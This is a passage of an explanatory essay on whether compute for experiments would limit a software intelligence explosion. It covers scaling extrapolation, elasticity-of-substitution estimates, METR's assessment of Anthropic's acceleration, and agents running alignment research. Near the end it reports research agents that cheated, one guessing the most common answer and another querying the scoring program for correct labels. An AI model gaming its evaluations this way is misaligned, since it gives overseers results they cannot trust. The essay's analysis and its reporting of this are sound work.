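They then extended these trends to 1.3 × 10²² operations, their figure for a notable model of 2023, and estimated how much less compute a developer needed than with an LSTM:

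| Source of the gain | Saving in compute |
|---|---|
| Replacing the LSTM with an early transformer | 352 times |
| Balancing network size and text as Chinchilla did | 3.7 times |
| All the other changes they included | 2.6 times |
| All of these together | about 3,360 times |

The savings in the first two rows depend on scale. Because savings multiply, Gundlach and colleagues compare their logarithms, and on that measure these two changes account for 88% of the total. An earlier study, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), attributed only about a fifth of all progress to the transformer, but noted that this share might be too low if the design also made it easier to use more compute.

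The figures are uncertain because they come from models with at most 29 million parameters. When Gundlach and colleagues made their estimate of how fast the transformer's lead grows 25% higher or lower, the two scale-dependent changes still provided most of the gain. They also left out some sources of progress, including better training data.

If the result is right, part of what looks like steady progress in algorithms came from using the same algorithms with more compute. That part would stop if the stock of chips stopped growing, even if researchers kept finding new ideas at the same rate. This problem is separate from the cost of testing and would remain even if small runs predicted large ones perfectly.

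In the study by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's growing lead was visible in tiny models, so small runs can predict an advance that depends on scale. But the researchers already knew that the transformer would win. They warn that some designs may do worse than existing ones at small scale and better at large scale. A researcher who tested such a design at a single small size would reject it.

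An invented example shows how hard these cases are. Suppose a new design's loss above the floor is 10% higher than the standard design's in a small run, but its α is 0.103 instead of 0.093. The new design catches up when compute has grown by a factor *k* for which

*k*^(0.103 − 0.093) = 1.10

which gives a *k* of about 14,000. A second pair of runs with 100 times the compute would show the gap narrowing from 10% to 5%, so a careful researcher would know that the design was worth pursuing. She would not know when it would pay off. If her second measurement is off by one percentage point and she sees a gap of 4% or 6%, she will predict that the designs cross after a 2,500-fold or a 140,000-fold increase in compute.

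### Testing in stages

Developers can reduce the cost of searching by testing many ideas at a small size and only the best ones at larger sizes. Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas, each with a ten-thousandth of the compute of a full-size run, then the best 100 at a thousandth and the best 10 at a hundredth. Each stage costs a tenth as much as a full-size run, so the whole search costs 30% as much, or about $130 million for a model like GPT-4.5. The main weakness is that the first stage will eliminate any idea that does worse at a small size but would do better at full size, unless the company tests every idea at two sizes and looks at the trend.

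Josephson discusses a similar objection from the forecaster Tom Davidson, who argues that researchers may be able to extrapolate from smaller experiments. Davidson adds that algorithmic progress hasn't slowed even though the world's chips can now support fewer frontier-scale runs. Josephson accepts this point but answers that "small" experiments at leading laboratories now use dozens or hundreds of H100 chips, enough to reveal many advances that depend on compute.

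That answer supports the claim that large laboratories have an advantage, but it weakens the claim that research as a whole is limited. At $2 per chip-hour, a week on 100 H100 chips costs about $34,000, less than a ten-thousandth of the estimate for GPT-4.5's final run. A leading company can afford many experiments of that size, so the limit on its research is looser if they are informative enough. How much such experiments reduce the need for frontier-scale runs is one of the main assumptions in economic models of an intelligence explosion.

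### What small models can't show

Small models are least informative about tasks they can't do at all. If two versions of a small model both fail every problem on a programming benchmark, their scores don't show which is better. Magnusson and colleagues instead compared the probability that small models assigned to correct solutions. On two programming benchmarks, this raised the accuracy of choices between training datasets from little better than chance to about 80%. It didn't work on two mathematics benchmarks, where small models could be used to predict which dataset would lead a large model to assign more probability to correct answers, but not which would lead it to get more answers right.

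Long agent tasks make the problem worse because one mistake can ruin the whole attempt. Suppose a task takes 20 steps and the agent has to get every one right:

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task |
|---|---|
| 50% | about 1 in a million |
| 90% | 12% |
| 99% | 82% |

Raising a small model's success on each step from 50% to 60% is a large improvement, but the model will still almost never complete the task. Researchers can score the steps separately, but the tests of driving planners showed that such scores may not reflect how errors build up or whether the agent recovers from them. There is also less evidence on scaling here, since Barnett, Sanderson and colleagues, and Gundlach and colleagues all concentrate on pre-training.

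Developers can avoid this problem by testing changes to post-training or the harness on an existing large model, but they can't do this for a new network design or a new mix of pre-training text.

Training can also become unstable at large sizes, so that the loss suddenly rises and may never recover. In Zhao and colleagues' study, two changes to the transformer clearly helped at 1.2 billion parameters, but a model with one of them failed to train at 3 billion. Some instability comes from settings that don't suit the larger size, and better rules for choosing those settings can prevent it. *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) traces one kind to a learning rate that is too low in the layer that turns words into numbers. But it points out that the theory behind μP assumes a network that is very wide compared with the number of training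 steps, whereas real runs have far more steps than width. The theory therefore can't guarantee that a long run will stay stable.

Other problems depend on the number of chips rather than the size of the model. Software that divides a training run among thousands of chips may work well on eight but badly on 10,000. Testing such software can need a large cluster, but only briefly. Barnett's examples include ZeRO, which saves memory by spreading the data structures used to train a model across many chips. Its developers needed about 50 times the computing speed of a single H100, but so few training steps that Barnett counts the total compute as negligible.

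## Would costly whole-system tests stop AI from accelerating its own development?

A laboratory needs chips for even small test runs. The pace of a software intelligence explosion would therefore depend on how much more a growing number of AI researchers could learn using the same chips. Economists study such questions with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs.

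### Researchers and chips as inputs

Here the output is research progress, *F*, and the inputs are research compute, *K*, and cognitive labour, *L*, which can come from people or AI. A common choice of formula is

*F* = (*γK*^*r* + (1 − *γ*)*L*^*r*)^(1/*r*), where *r* = (σ − 1)/σ

The weight γ (gamma) is the importance of compute relative to labour. The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily one input can replace the other.

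Suppose both weights are 0.5, and today's levels of compute, labour and progress all count as 1. The number of researchers then rises a thousandfold while compute stays at 1. If σ is 0.5, *r* is −1 and

*F* = 1 / (0.5/1 + 0.5/1,000) ≈ 2

If σ is 2, *r* is 0.5 and

*F* = (0.5 × √1 + 0.5 × √1,000)² ≈ 266

The same thousandfold increase doubles the pace of research in one case and multiplies it by 266 in the other. When σ is below 1, economists call the inputs complements, and the fixed stock of compute limits how fast research can go. With σ at 0.5, even an unlimited number of researchers could at most double the pace. When σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes and there is no limit.

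Researchers substitute thought for compute when they choose experiments more carefully, stop failing runs early or answer a question by calculation. If they can judge ideas only by running whole systems, and no amount of thought reduces the number or size of those runs, σ is low.

AI researchers also need chips to run on. If a company used half its experiment chips to run them, the ceiling at an elasticity of 0.5 would fall from 2 to 1, so even unlimited AI researchers would not speed up research. At an elasticity of 2, a thousandfold increase in labour would still make research 261 times faster.

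### What four companies' spending suggests

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ from the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. If chips can easily replace researchers, a company should buy many more chips per researcher when wages rise relative to the price of compute. In the formula, σ is the strength of that response:

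ln(research compute per worker) = σ × ln(wage / price of compute) + constant

Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over the period, and compute per worker rose by an even larger factor. The estimate of σ was 2.58, which suggests that compute and labour are strong substitutes. At that value, companies use about six times as much compute per worker when the wage doubles relative to the price of compute.

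But useful experiments may need to grow as models do. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a version in which the input is the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

*E* = *x* × research compute / training compute

Here *x* is an extrapolation factor, which measures how far researchers can extrapolate from experiments below frontier scale. Training runs grew so fast that the price of one near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages, even though each calculation became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if they couldn't do without such experiments. This time the estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

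The two estimates use the same companies, wages and chip prices. They differ because they make different assumptions about how large a useful experiment has to be, and the data can't show which assumption is right.

The higher estimate is also less reliable than it looks. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of compute differently, it fell from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the dividing line of 1. When they used only data from 2020 onwards, it was 1.49, with a margin of error that includes 1. The near-frontier estimate stayed well below 1 in all their checks, ranging from −0.77 to 0.13.

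### When an explosion follows

Whitfill and Wu then asked what each elasticity implies once AI can fully replace human researchers. They assume that the quality of algorithms, *A*, improves at the rate

d*A*/d*t* = *θA*^*φ* *F*^*λ*

*θ* (theta) is a constant. *φ* (phi) measures how past progress affects the difficulty of finding further improvements, and *λ* (lambda) how strongly research effort speeds them up. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, so labour grows in proportion to *A*. Progress then accelerates explosively under these conditions:

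| Elasticity of substitution | Condition for an explosion |
|---|---|
| Below 1 | *φ* > 1 |
| Exactly 1 | *φ* + (1 − *γ*)*λ* > 1 |
| Above 1 | *φ* + *λ* > 1 |

Chan and colleagues' average estimates across three fields of AI research are equivalent to a *φ* of about −0.01 and a *λ* of 1.40. Their sum, 1.39, is high enough for an explosion if compute and labour are substitutes. If the elasticity of substitution is exactly 1 and the two have equal weights, the total is 0.69, which is too low. If the elasticity is below 1, only *φ* matters, and it is far too low. Whitfill and Wu point out that a *φ* above 1 would let a fixed team of human researchers set off an explosion without AI, which they find implausible.

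The two exponents are very uncertain, and a *λ* of 1.40 is higher than Whitfill and Wu allow, since they expect a larger research force to duplicate some of its work. But the elasticity determines the outcome for almost any plausible values of the exponents.

Some models allow an intelligence explosion even when the elasticity is low. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) divides research into tasks that only people can do and tasks that AI can do. Tadepalli's baseline elasticity between them is 0.61, yet an explosion remains possible because AI keeps taking over human tasks. An explosion occurs in 49% of his simulations with randomly chosen inputs, though he says this figure is not a probability.

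Tadepalli deliberately leaves experimental compute out of his model and counts only the compute that runs AI researchers, so the model can't show whether compute-heavy tests would prevent an intelligence explosion. Even if AI took over every task that people do in a laboratory, training a test model would still require chips.

### Learning more from smaller experiments

If researchers can reliably extrapolate from runs with a thousandth of the frontier compute, the factor *x* is 1,000. This does not remove the bottleneck. A constant *x* changes neither the estimate of σ nor the conditions for an explosion, because today's researchers already benefit from it. They can run 1,000 experiments where they might have run one, but without more compute, a millionfold increase in researchers would not raise that number.

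More efficient algorithms don't raise that number by themselves either. An algorithm that halves the compute needed for a given result makes small experiments more informative, but it also improves the frontier model by the same factor, so the gap between the two stays the same.

If AI researchers keep getting better at extrapolation, *x* grows and the number of useful experiments rises without any new chips. In the example with an elasticity of 0.5 and a thousandfold increase in labour, a tenfold rise in *x* lifts research output from 2 to about 20.

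The model also shows how fast *x* would have to grow. Suppose it rises in proportion to *A*^*ψ* (psi). When the elasticity is below 1, the number of experiments sets the pace in the long run, so *F* also grows in proportion to *A*^*ψ*, as long as *ψ* is no more than 1. The condition for an explosion becomes

*φ* + *ψλ* > 1

With the estimates from Chan and colleagues, *ψ* has to exceed 0.72. Each doubling in algorithm quality would therefore have to let researchers learn as much as before from experiments about 1.65 times smaller. After ten doublings, the experiments would be about 150 times smaller.

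For a model like GPT-4.5, that would shrink a test run from $430,000 to under $3,000. A run that small might be enough to compare two ways of predicting text, but probably not two ways of training an agent for long tasks. So *x* could keep rising for some kinds of research but not others.

### How companies divide their compute

Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute. They estimated them from one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied this ratio to all four companies in every year.

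The ratio is doubtful even for OpenAI in 2024. According to figures Epoch AI collected, the company spent $3 billion on training compute and recorded $1 billion for research, but that $1 billion was one year's share of a cost spread over several years. If OpenAI spread the cost over two years, as Epoch AI guesses, research spending was $2 billion, or two thirds of training spending. If it spread the cost over four years, research spending was $4 billion, which is more than training spending. Nobody outside the company knows exactly what it counted under each heading.

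The ratio changes much more if training includes only the final runs of released models, as Denain and Wu define it. Their percentages imply that OpenAI spent about nine times as much on the rest of its research and development as on final runs, Z.ai seven times and MiniMax more than three times.

If the ratio were wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not matter, because it would change only the constant in the equation. But the ratio evidently changes. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent more on research and development compute in 2025 than in 2024, yet used less compute for GPT-5's final training run than for GPT-4.5's. That shift came after the period Whitfill and Wu studied, but if the ratio can change so much in a year, it is unlikely to have stayed the same for the previous decade.

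This assumption weakens the near-frontier estimate most. The number of experiments depends on the ratio of research compute to training compute, which the assumption fixes at one third in every observation. If the number of experiments never changes, the data can't show how companies trade experiments against labour. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate could be badly wrong, so it is weak evidence that the need for large tests would stop an intelligence explosion.

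In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026), Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call the findings on the elasticity inconclusive. They would like AI companies to give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and compute. Since that is expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much faster their work would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

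To be useful, the survey would need to cover a larger increase in researchers than a doubling. With equal weights, doubling the researchers speeds up research by 33% if the elasticity is 0.5 and by 46% if it is 2, and few managers could tell these apart. A question about ten times as many researchers would work better, because research would speed up 1.8-fold with an elasticity of 0.5 and 4.3-fold with an elasticity of 2.

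AI companies also need chips to serve customers, which leaves fewer for experiments. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI split its 2025 compute about equally between research and development and running its models, mostly for users. It estimates that Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on research and development compute that year and about $2.7 billion on running models. OpenAI could therefore have roughly doubled its research compute by closing its products, but it would have lost the revenue that helps pay for chips.

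AI systems that do research are a newer source of demand for the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 statement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. They found no public figures for the current size of that share at any company.

In practice, the total supply of compute isn't fixed. OpenAI's computing capacity grew about 17-fold between the end of 2023 and the end of 2025. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* put growth in compute spending at fourfold a year for Anthropic and threefold for OpenAI. A fixed stock of chips is a fair assumption for an intelligence explosion lasting a few months, but over several years new chips would keep raising any limit set by compute.

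### Would compute become the limit only late in an explosion?

In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Davidson accepts that compute may eventually limit such an explosion, but argues that it may not do so until the explosion is well under way. He is answering sceptics who borrow estimates of the elasticity of substitution from other industries, such as one of 0.7 for labour and capital in American manufacturing. If labour and compute were weighted equally, that figure would mean AI software could never improve more than about six times as fast as it does now.

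The ceiling is very sensitive to the elasticity. It also depends on the weights. Davidson gives labour and compute equal weight, but if companies spend their money efficiently, each input's weight should match its share of spending. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that researchers' pay makes up about a third of the cost of developing a model. Using that share gives much lower ceilings:

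| Elasticity | Maximum speedup with equal weights | Maximum speedup if labour's weight is one third |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 0.71 | 6 | 3 |
| 0.83 | 32 | 8 |
| 0.87 | 102 | 15 |
| 0.91 | 1,024 | 58 |
| 1.00 | No limit | No limit |

Davidson infers the elasticity from the largest speed-up that extra researchers could produce. He considers it implausible that an unlimited number of superhuman researchers couldn't make progress ten times faster, and somewhat implausible that they couldn't make it 30 times faster. They could improve every part of the software, design better experiments and stop bad ones early. A washing-machine factory has few comparable ways to replace machinery with thought. He concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1.

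That conclusion rests on his own judgement and on conversations with AI researchers, and he admits that a sceptic could accept a low maximum speed. But his case against borrowing numbers from manufacturing is strong. The usual studies cover roughly twofold changes in the ratio of labour to capital, whereas an explosion would change it many thousandfold. They also measure the effect of adding workers, but AI systems doing research might think faster and better as well. In a survey of eight AI researchers, the median guess was that progress would be six times faster if everyone at their company were as good as its best employee.

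Davidson also notes that elasticities tend to be higher over longer periods, perhaps because companies find new methods that suit the inputs they have. A factory may take decades to reorganise, but he thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise a laboratory in days or weeks. That timescale seems optimistic if they have to test the new methods on whole systems too.

His most useful point about testing is that AI can improve by several routes, and researchers can choose the one that needs the least compute. If new network designs need large training runs, researchers can work on harnesses instead. A shortage of compute would hold back progress only if every route needed a lot of it, or if the routes that need little ran out.

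Whether compute becomes a bottleneck only late depends on how large a slowdown one considers significant. If labour and compute have equal weights, a thousand times as much labour makes research 32 times faster at an elasticity of substitution of 1 and 10 times faster at 0.83. Davidson regards this difference as small, although a threefold gap would matter a great deal to anyone trying to keep up. With 100,000 times as much labour, research is 316 times faster at an elasticity of 1 and 20 times faster at 0.83. So compute starts to slow progress early, but it needn't prevent a large acceleration.

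Davidson puts the chance of an explosion despite compute bottlenecks at 10% to 40%. He defines an explosion as algorithmic progress in under a year, with no new hardware, that is equivalent to having at least 100,000 times more training compute.

### Slow corporations

Another way to judge how much extra researchers would help is to imagine having far fewer. A thought experiment from 2025 compares three AI companies that have the same total amount of compute but very different amounts of labour:

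| | Slow company | Ordinary company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers | 800 of middling ability | 4,000 of mixed ability | 200,000, all world-class |
| H100 chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |

The automated company represents a laboratory whose AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people, so they do 50 years of thinking in one calendar year. The slow company would presumably achieve less than a tenth of what the ordinary one does. If losing that much labour is so damaging, the argument goes, gaining a similar amount should make research at least ten times faster, because it would be odd if extra ability stopped helping at exactly the level today's researchers have.

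Under the production function, someone could accept the first half of this argument and reject the second. With equal weights and an elasticity of 0.5, the slow company has about 1/260 of the ordinary company's working time and makes less than 1% as much progress. Under the same assumptions, the automated company has 2,500 times the ordinary company's working time but makes only twice as much progress. Labour and compute are in balance at the ordinary company, so cutting labour reduces progress far more than adding labour increases it.

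Companies' spending decisions could explain that balance, since a company would spend its next dollar on whichever it needed more, chips or researchers. Companies do compete fiercely for both, which suggests that more of either would still help. But they can't hire people who think 50 times as fast, so their spending can't have balanced compute against that kind of labour. The thought experiment is therefore a good reason to doubt a ceiling as low as 2, though it can't rule one out.

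The thought experiment also seems more persuasive than it should, partly because we picture today's company suddenly having to do everything in a week. That company would flounder because it couldn't finish a normal training run. But a company that had always worked under such conditions would have developed methods to suit them, and might do much better than we imagine.

### Is the frontier a real requirement?

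The discussion of the slow corporations turned into a dispute about whether experiments are a bottleneck. Compute for AI research has grown by a factor of millions since 2012, far more than the number of researchers. If raw compute and labour were strong complements, companies should by now have more chips than their researchers can use, but they still want more. Defenders of a bottleneck reply that the scarce input is near-frontier experiments, and that companies can't run many more of those than before because the compute each one needs has grown with their budgets.

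The objection to this reply is that "frontier" only means the largest size anyone currently trains. A company that wants an AI able to do research should care which methods work at the size such an AI needs, which need not be the size of the year's largest run. Discoveries can also remain useful far beyond the scale at which researchers made them. The transformer, for example, was developed in 2017 on much smaller models and is still used today.

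A company could also aim for a smaller model, trained with 10²⁵ operations instead of 10²⁸, and run 1,000 times as many tests close to that size. It would then have to make up for a thousandfold reduction in training compute with better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from threefold to tenfold a year. At those rates, catching up would take between three and just over six years. If the extra tests and AI researchers made progress ten times faster, it would take four to eight months.

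The calculation is less favourable if progress depends on scale. The same list includes an estimate by Gundlach and colleagues that pre-training algorithms improve only 1.5-fold a year at small scale. At that rate, the company would need 17 years, or about 20 months if progress were ten times as fast.

Reasoning models and tool use are a good historical example for those who argue that AI research needs whole-system tests. Researchers could hardly have developed either through experiments on models the size of GPT-2, because those models were too weak to learn to reason or use tools.

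However, this example shows that experiments need a certain absolute size, which isn't the same as a fixed fraction of the largest run. An absolute requirement gets easier to meet as companies buy chips and improve their algorithms. Epoch AI estimates that a laboratory with chips equivalent to a million H100s could do dozens of GPT-4-scale runs at once, and OpenAI had more computing power than that at the end of 2025. Tests will remain a bottleneck only if each new generation of methods needs a larger model than the last. That has happened several times, but nobody has shown that it must continue.

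### Waiting for results

A company with plenty of chips may still have to wait for one test to finish before it can plan the next. GPT-4.5's training run took roughly four months, and fewer than three runs of that length fit into a year one after another. If each run took nine days, 40 would fit. Doubling the number of chips allows more consecutive runs only if the company can spread a single run over more chips, which becomes harder as the chips have to exchange more data at every training step.

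The production function doesn't account for such delays. Suppose each generation of AI takes three months of research and three months of training. If AI researchers cut the research to a day, new generations arrive about twice as often, and adding more researchers can't speed them up further unless it shortens the training.

Forethought answers that better algorithms have always made experiments and training runs more efficient, so runs could keep getting shorter. But if a new algorithm halves the compute needed for a given result, a company can train the same model in half the time or a better model in the same time, not both. Cutting a run from three months to one on the same chips gives up two thirds of the compute. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, making up that loss takes about a year of progress. An AI laboratory moving ten times as fast would make it up in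 five weeks, so shorter runs could quickly become worthwhile.

Developers can also avoid repeating pre-training, the longest step, by repeatedly improving one pre-trained model. But post-training also takes time, especially with large models, which are slower to work through practice tasks. Epoch AI believes this is partly why OpenAI built GPT-5 on a smaller model than GPT-4.5. Post-training a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have taken too much time or too much compute for experiments, and competitors were already ahead in coding.

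Long agent tasks make the delay worse. Suppose an agent needs eight hours to attempt a software project, and training takes 100 rounds, with the model updated on its scores after each round. The training lasts at least 800 hours, or 33 days, whether the company runs ten attempts in each round or 10,000. Continuous updating, which ScaleRL uses, keeps chips from sitting idle while the slowest attempts finish, but the score of an eight-hour attempt still isn't available until the attempt ends. Developers can shorten the wait by making the model work faster or by scoring unfinished attempts, but an early score may miss a mistake that ruins the project in its final hour.

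## What has happened as AI systems have taken on AI research?

By 2026 AI systems were doing a good part of the research work at the leading companies, so economists no longer had to rely entirely on formulas to judge how much extra research labour could achieve. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside study of the effect.

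### Twice as fast at Anthropic

A METR team worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with effort roughly equivalent to two or three people working full time. They interviewed about 15 Anthropic staff and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

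The main published measurement is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa (2026) explains in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that other assumptions about task difficulty give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that most of them fit the data about equally well. When METR included other developers' models, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic may also have had an unusually slow period before late 2025, which would make the later pace seem faster by comparison.

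Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone could fit a single jump with no lasting change of pace. Adding unreleased internal models raises the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9 and makes a lasting change more likely.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably contributed a lot at first. A new training method can also speed up progress without AI doing any of the research. Epoch AI found that reasoning models improved two to three times as fast as other models on three measures of capability, but it found no acceleration on a fourth. But the first reasoning models came out during METR's baseline period, so they don't easily explain a further speedup afterward.

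METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, according to Lorica (2026) in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. This finding bears most directly on whether tests limit research, but outsiders have to take it on trust. Anthropic had the right to redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The redactions covered estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, among other material. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that this made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details could show other laboratories how to go faster.

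### More ideas and more chips

METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Frontier-scale runs are therefore probably not the only useful tests, because if they were, Anthropic could hardly have doubled its pace without many more of them. METR's finding does not show how much the company increased its compute for smaller experiments.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much faster the researchers themselves must be working. She works at METR but had no part in the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. Suppose each used to supply half of the progress. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, the total doubles only when algorithms improve three times as fast:

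0.5 + 3 × 0.5 = 2

If algorithms used to supply two thirds of the progress, algorithmic progress 2.5 times as fast is enough. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. She assumes that labour and experiment compute matter equally and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 1. Research output then grows with the square root of labour, so researchers would have to be four to nine times as productive. She raises this to about ten because ideas get harder to find.

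Anthropic's staff gave a similar number in informal polls, saying that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. But they voted with emoji reactions on Slack, and METR treated the result as very loose evidence.

Cotra's calculation assumes that experiment compute didn't also speed up. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, thinks it did, because a company whose researchers suddenly produce more ideas has a strong reason to buy more compute for testing them. He uses the formula

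software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

Researchers would have to be 5.3 times as productive to make software progress 2.5 times faster with no extra compute. If research compute grows in step with their productivity, they only have to be 2.5 times as productive. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the post, Tadepalli divides METR's 80% into 44% for AI and 36% for research compute.

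Tadepalli infers the extra compute from what a sensible company would do, not from Anthropic's records. Buying chips at short notice is expensive, and moving chips away from customers reduces revenue. If the cost of additional compute rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling, his method would again attribute the full 80% to AI. Still, his argument suggests why METR could find no serious shortage of experiment compute for the next 12 months even if tests are a large part of the cost of research. A company with enough money can meet the demand for tests by buying chips, at least for a while.

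The interviews support the idea that testing has become a bigger constraint. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to program, and that they now try far more. Another said they were "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". These are remarks by a few people at one company, and the second researcher named ideas as well as compute.

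Waiting for tests could also explain why staff feel 12 times faster when the models improve only about twice as fast. Suppose the wait takes up a third of the time between having an idea and knowing whether it works, and AI makes everything else 12 times faster. The whole cycle speeds up by a factor of only

1 / (1/3 + (2/3)/12) ≈ 2.6

This is close to the speedup in algorithms that Cotra's calculation requires. But the staff may have overestimated their own speed, or the extra ideas may be worse than the ones they would have tried anyway.

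### Agents that run their own experiments

Most of METR's evidence concerns AI helping people. In August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* described agents that did the whole cycle of research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose ten alignment failures, which are cases where a model behaves in a way its developers don't want. These included deception, flattering the user's opinions and giving in to requests designed to get around a model's safety training. For each failure, they picked a small open model with roughly 2 to 7 billion parameters.

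Four agents first surveyed the published research on the failure. Five more, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each one proposed a way to train the model, wrote the code and trained the model for about 30 minutes on one H200 chip. A separate program scored the result, and the agent used the score to choose its next attempt. The agents shared their findings and a ranking of every method tried so far.

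On each benchmark, the score was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(trained model's score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A method that raised a score from 0.6 to 0.9 would therefore get 0.75. For each failure, Chen and colleagues combined the results of three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, which is zero if any benchmark shows no improvement. They also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. Each of these trials was a whole-system test on a small model.

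The agents found a method that worked for all ten failures. The best methods also improved results on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and they worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. In a further experiment, one group of 12 agents spent a week on a 32-billion-parameter model and another spent a week on a 72-billion-parameter one. Each group reduced all ten failures at once.

A 4.7-fold increase in size is small compared with the gap between these models and frontier models. The agents also started from finished models, so they never had to repeat pre-training. Their success shows that quick whole-system tests can guide research on post-training, but it is little evidence of whether such tests can guide research on new network designs.

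For comparison, 28 experienced safety researchers proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human method on all seven. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap for deception, while the human researchers closed 20%.

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison was uneven. The human researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea but couldn't revise it after seeing a score. The agents' best method was the top scorer of about 150, so some of its lead was probably luck. Training those methods took about 75 chip-hours, which costs a few hundred dollars at most. Running five agents for the full 48 hours at $4 an hour each would add $960.

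The agents' main advantage may have been the number of tests they ran. If a test takes half an hour, agents that start from a poor idea lose only an afternoon. When Chen and colleagues gave new groups of agents a human researcher's idea to start from, they did no better than groups that chose their own direction. Groups that explored a wider range of ideas didn't get better results either.

### Where a quick test exists

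In an earlier Anthropic experiment with a similar design, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had agents look for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's judgements of the right answers. A method scored 0 if the strong model only matched the weaker one, and 1 if it matched a strong model trained on correct answers. According to Anthropic, nine agents reached 0.97 on a set of chat data after 800 hours of combined work, which cost about $18,000.

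The agents' methods transferred unevenly to other tasks. *Autonomous Claude Researchers Unlock Near-Full Model Potential in Lab*, a summary of the experiment, gives 0.94 for mathematics but only 0.47 for code. It also describes agents that cheated. One guessed the most common answer to mathematics problems, and another queried the scoring program to discover the correct labels. Chen and colleagues likewise found that when agents optimised a single benchmark, their results did not carry over to others. A quick test speeds up research only if good results on it carry over to what researchers care about.

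AI's clearest research successes so far seem to be mostly in areas where such tests exist. AlphaEvolve's kernels took moments to check, and the safety agents got a score after about half an hour of training. By contrast, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers had seen "signs of life".

Half-hour tests also let a single agent learn from its mistakes many times. The five agents tried 150 methods, or about 30 each. If every attempt took as long as GPT-4.5's final training run, 30 attempts in a row would take more than ten years.

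But the cluster may come from how clearly the tasks can be scored rather than how quickly. A task that a program can score in minutes usually has a definite right answer, and reinforcement learning has made models especially good at such tasks. Researchers also choose measurable problems to test agents on. Chen and colleagues, for example, picked alignment failures partly because public benchmarks already existed for them.

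Pre-training research could help distinguish between the two explanations. It is scored by the loss on unseen text, which is as clear a measure as any benchmark, but a convincing test takes much longer than in post-training. If agents did well at post-training research and badly at pre-training research, slow tests would be the more likely explanation.

### Judging ideas without running them

A researcher who could tell good ideas from bad ones by reading them would need fewer tests. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton) measured this ability in AI models by asking them which proposal experienced researchers preferred in each of 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety experiments. The best model agreed with the researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for a human expert. Random guessing on 92 pairs would usually score between 40% and 60%, so the best model was barely distinguishable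 from guessing.

The difference between 60% and 77% grows when there are many ideas to choose from. Suppose a laboratory has eight ideas and can afford to test one. It holds a knockout tournament, with a judge choosing the better idea in each pair. The best idea has to survive three rounds:

| Judge | Correct choices in each pair | Chance that the best idea wins |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 50% | 13% |
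| Best model | 60% | 22% |
| Human expert | 77% | 46% |

This assumes that the judge is equally accurate in every round and that the experts' preferences are right, which nobody has established. Anthropic explains that evaluations of proposals are hard to verify, so the benchmark uses human judgement as its standard and focuses on cases where people agree. A model could disagree with the experts and still be right about how an experiment would turn out.

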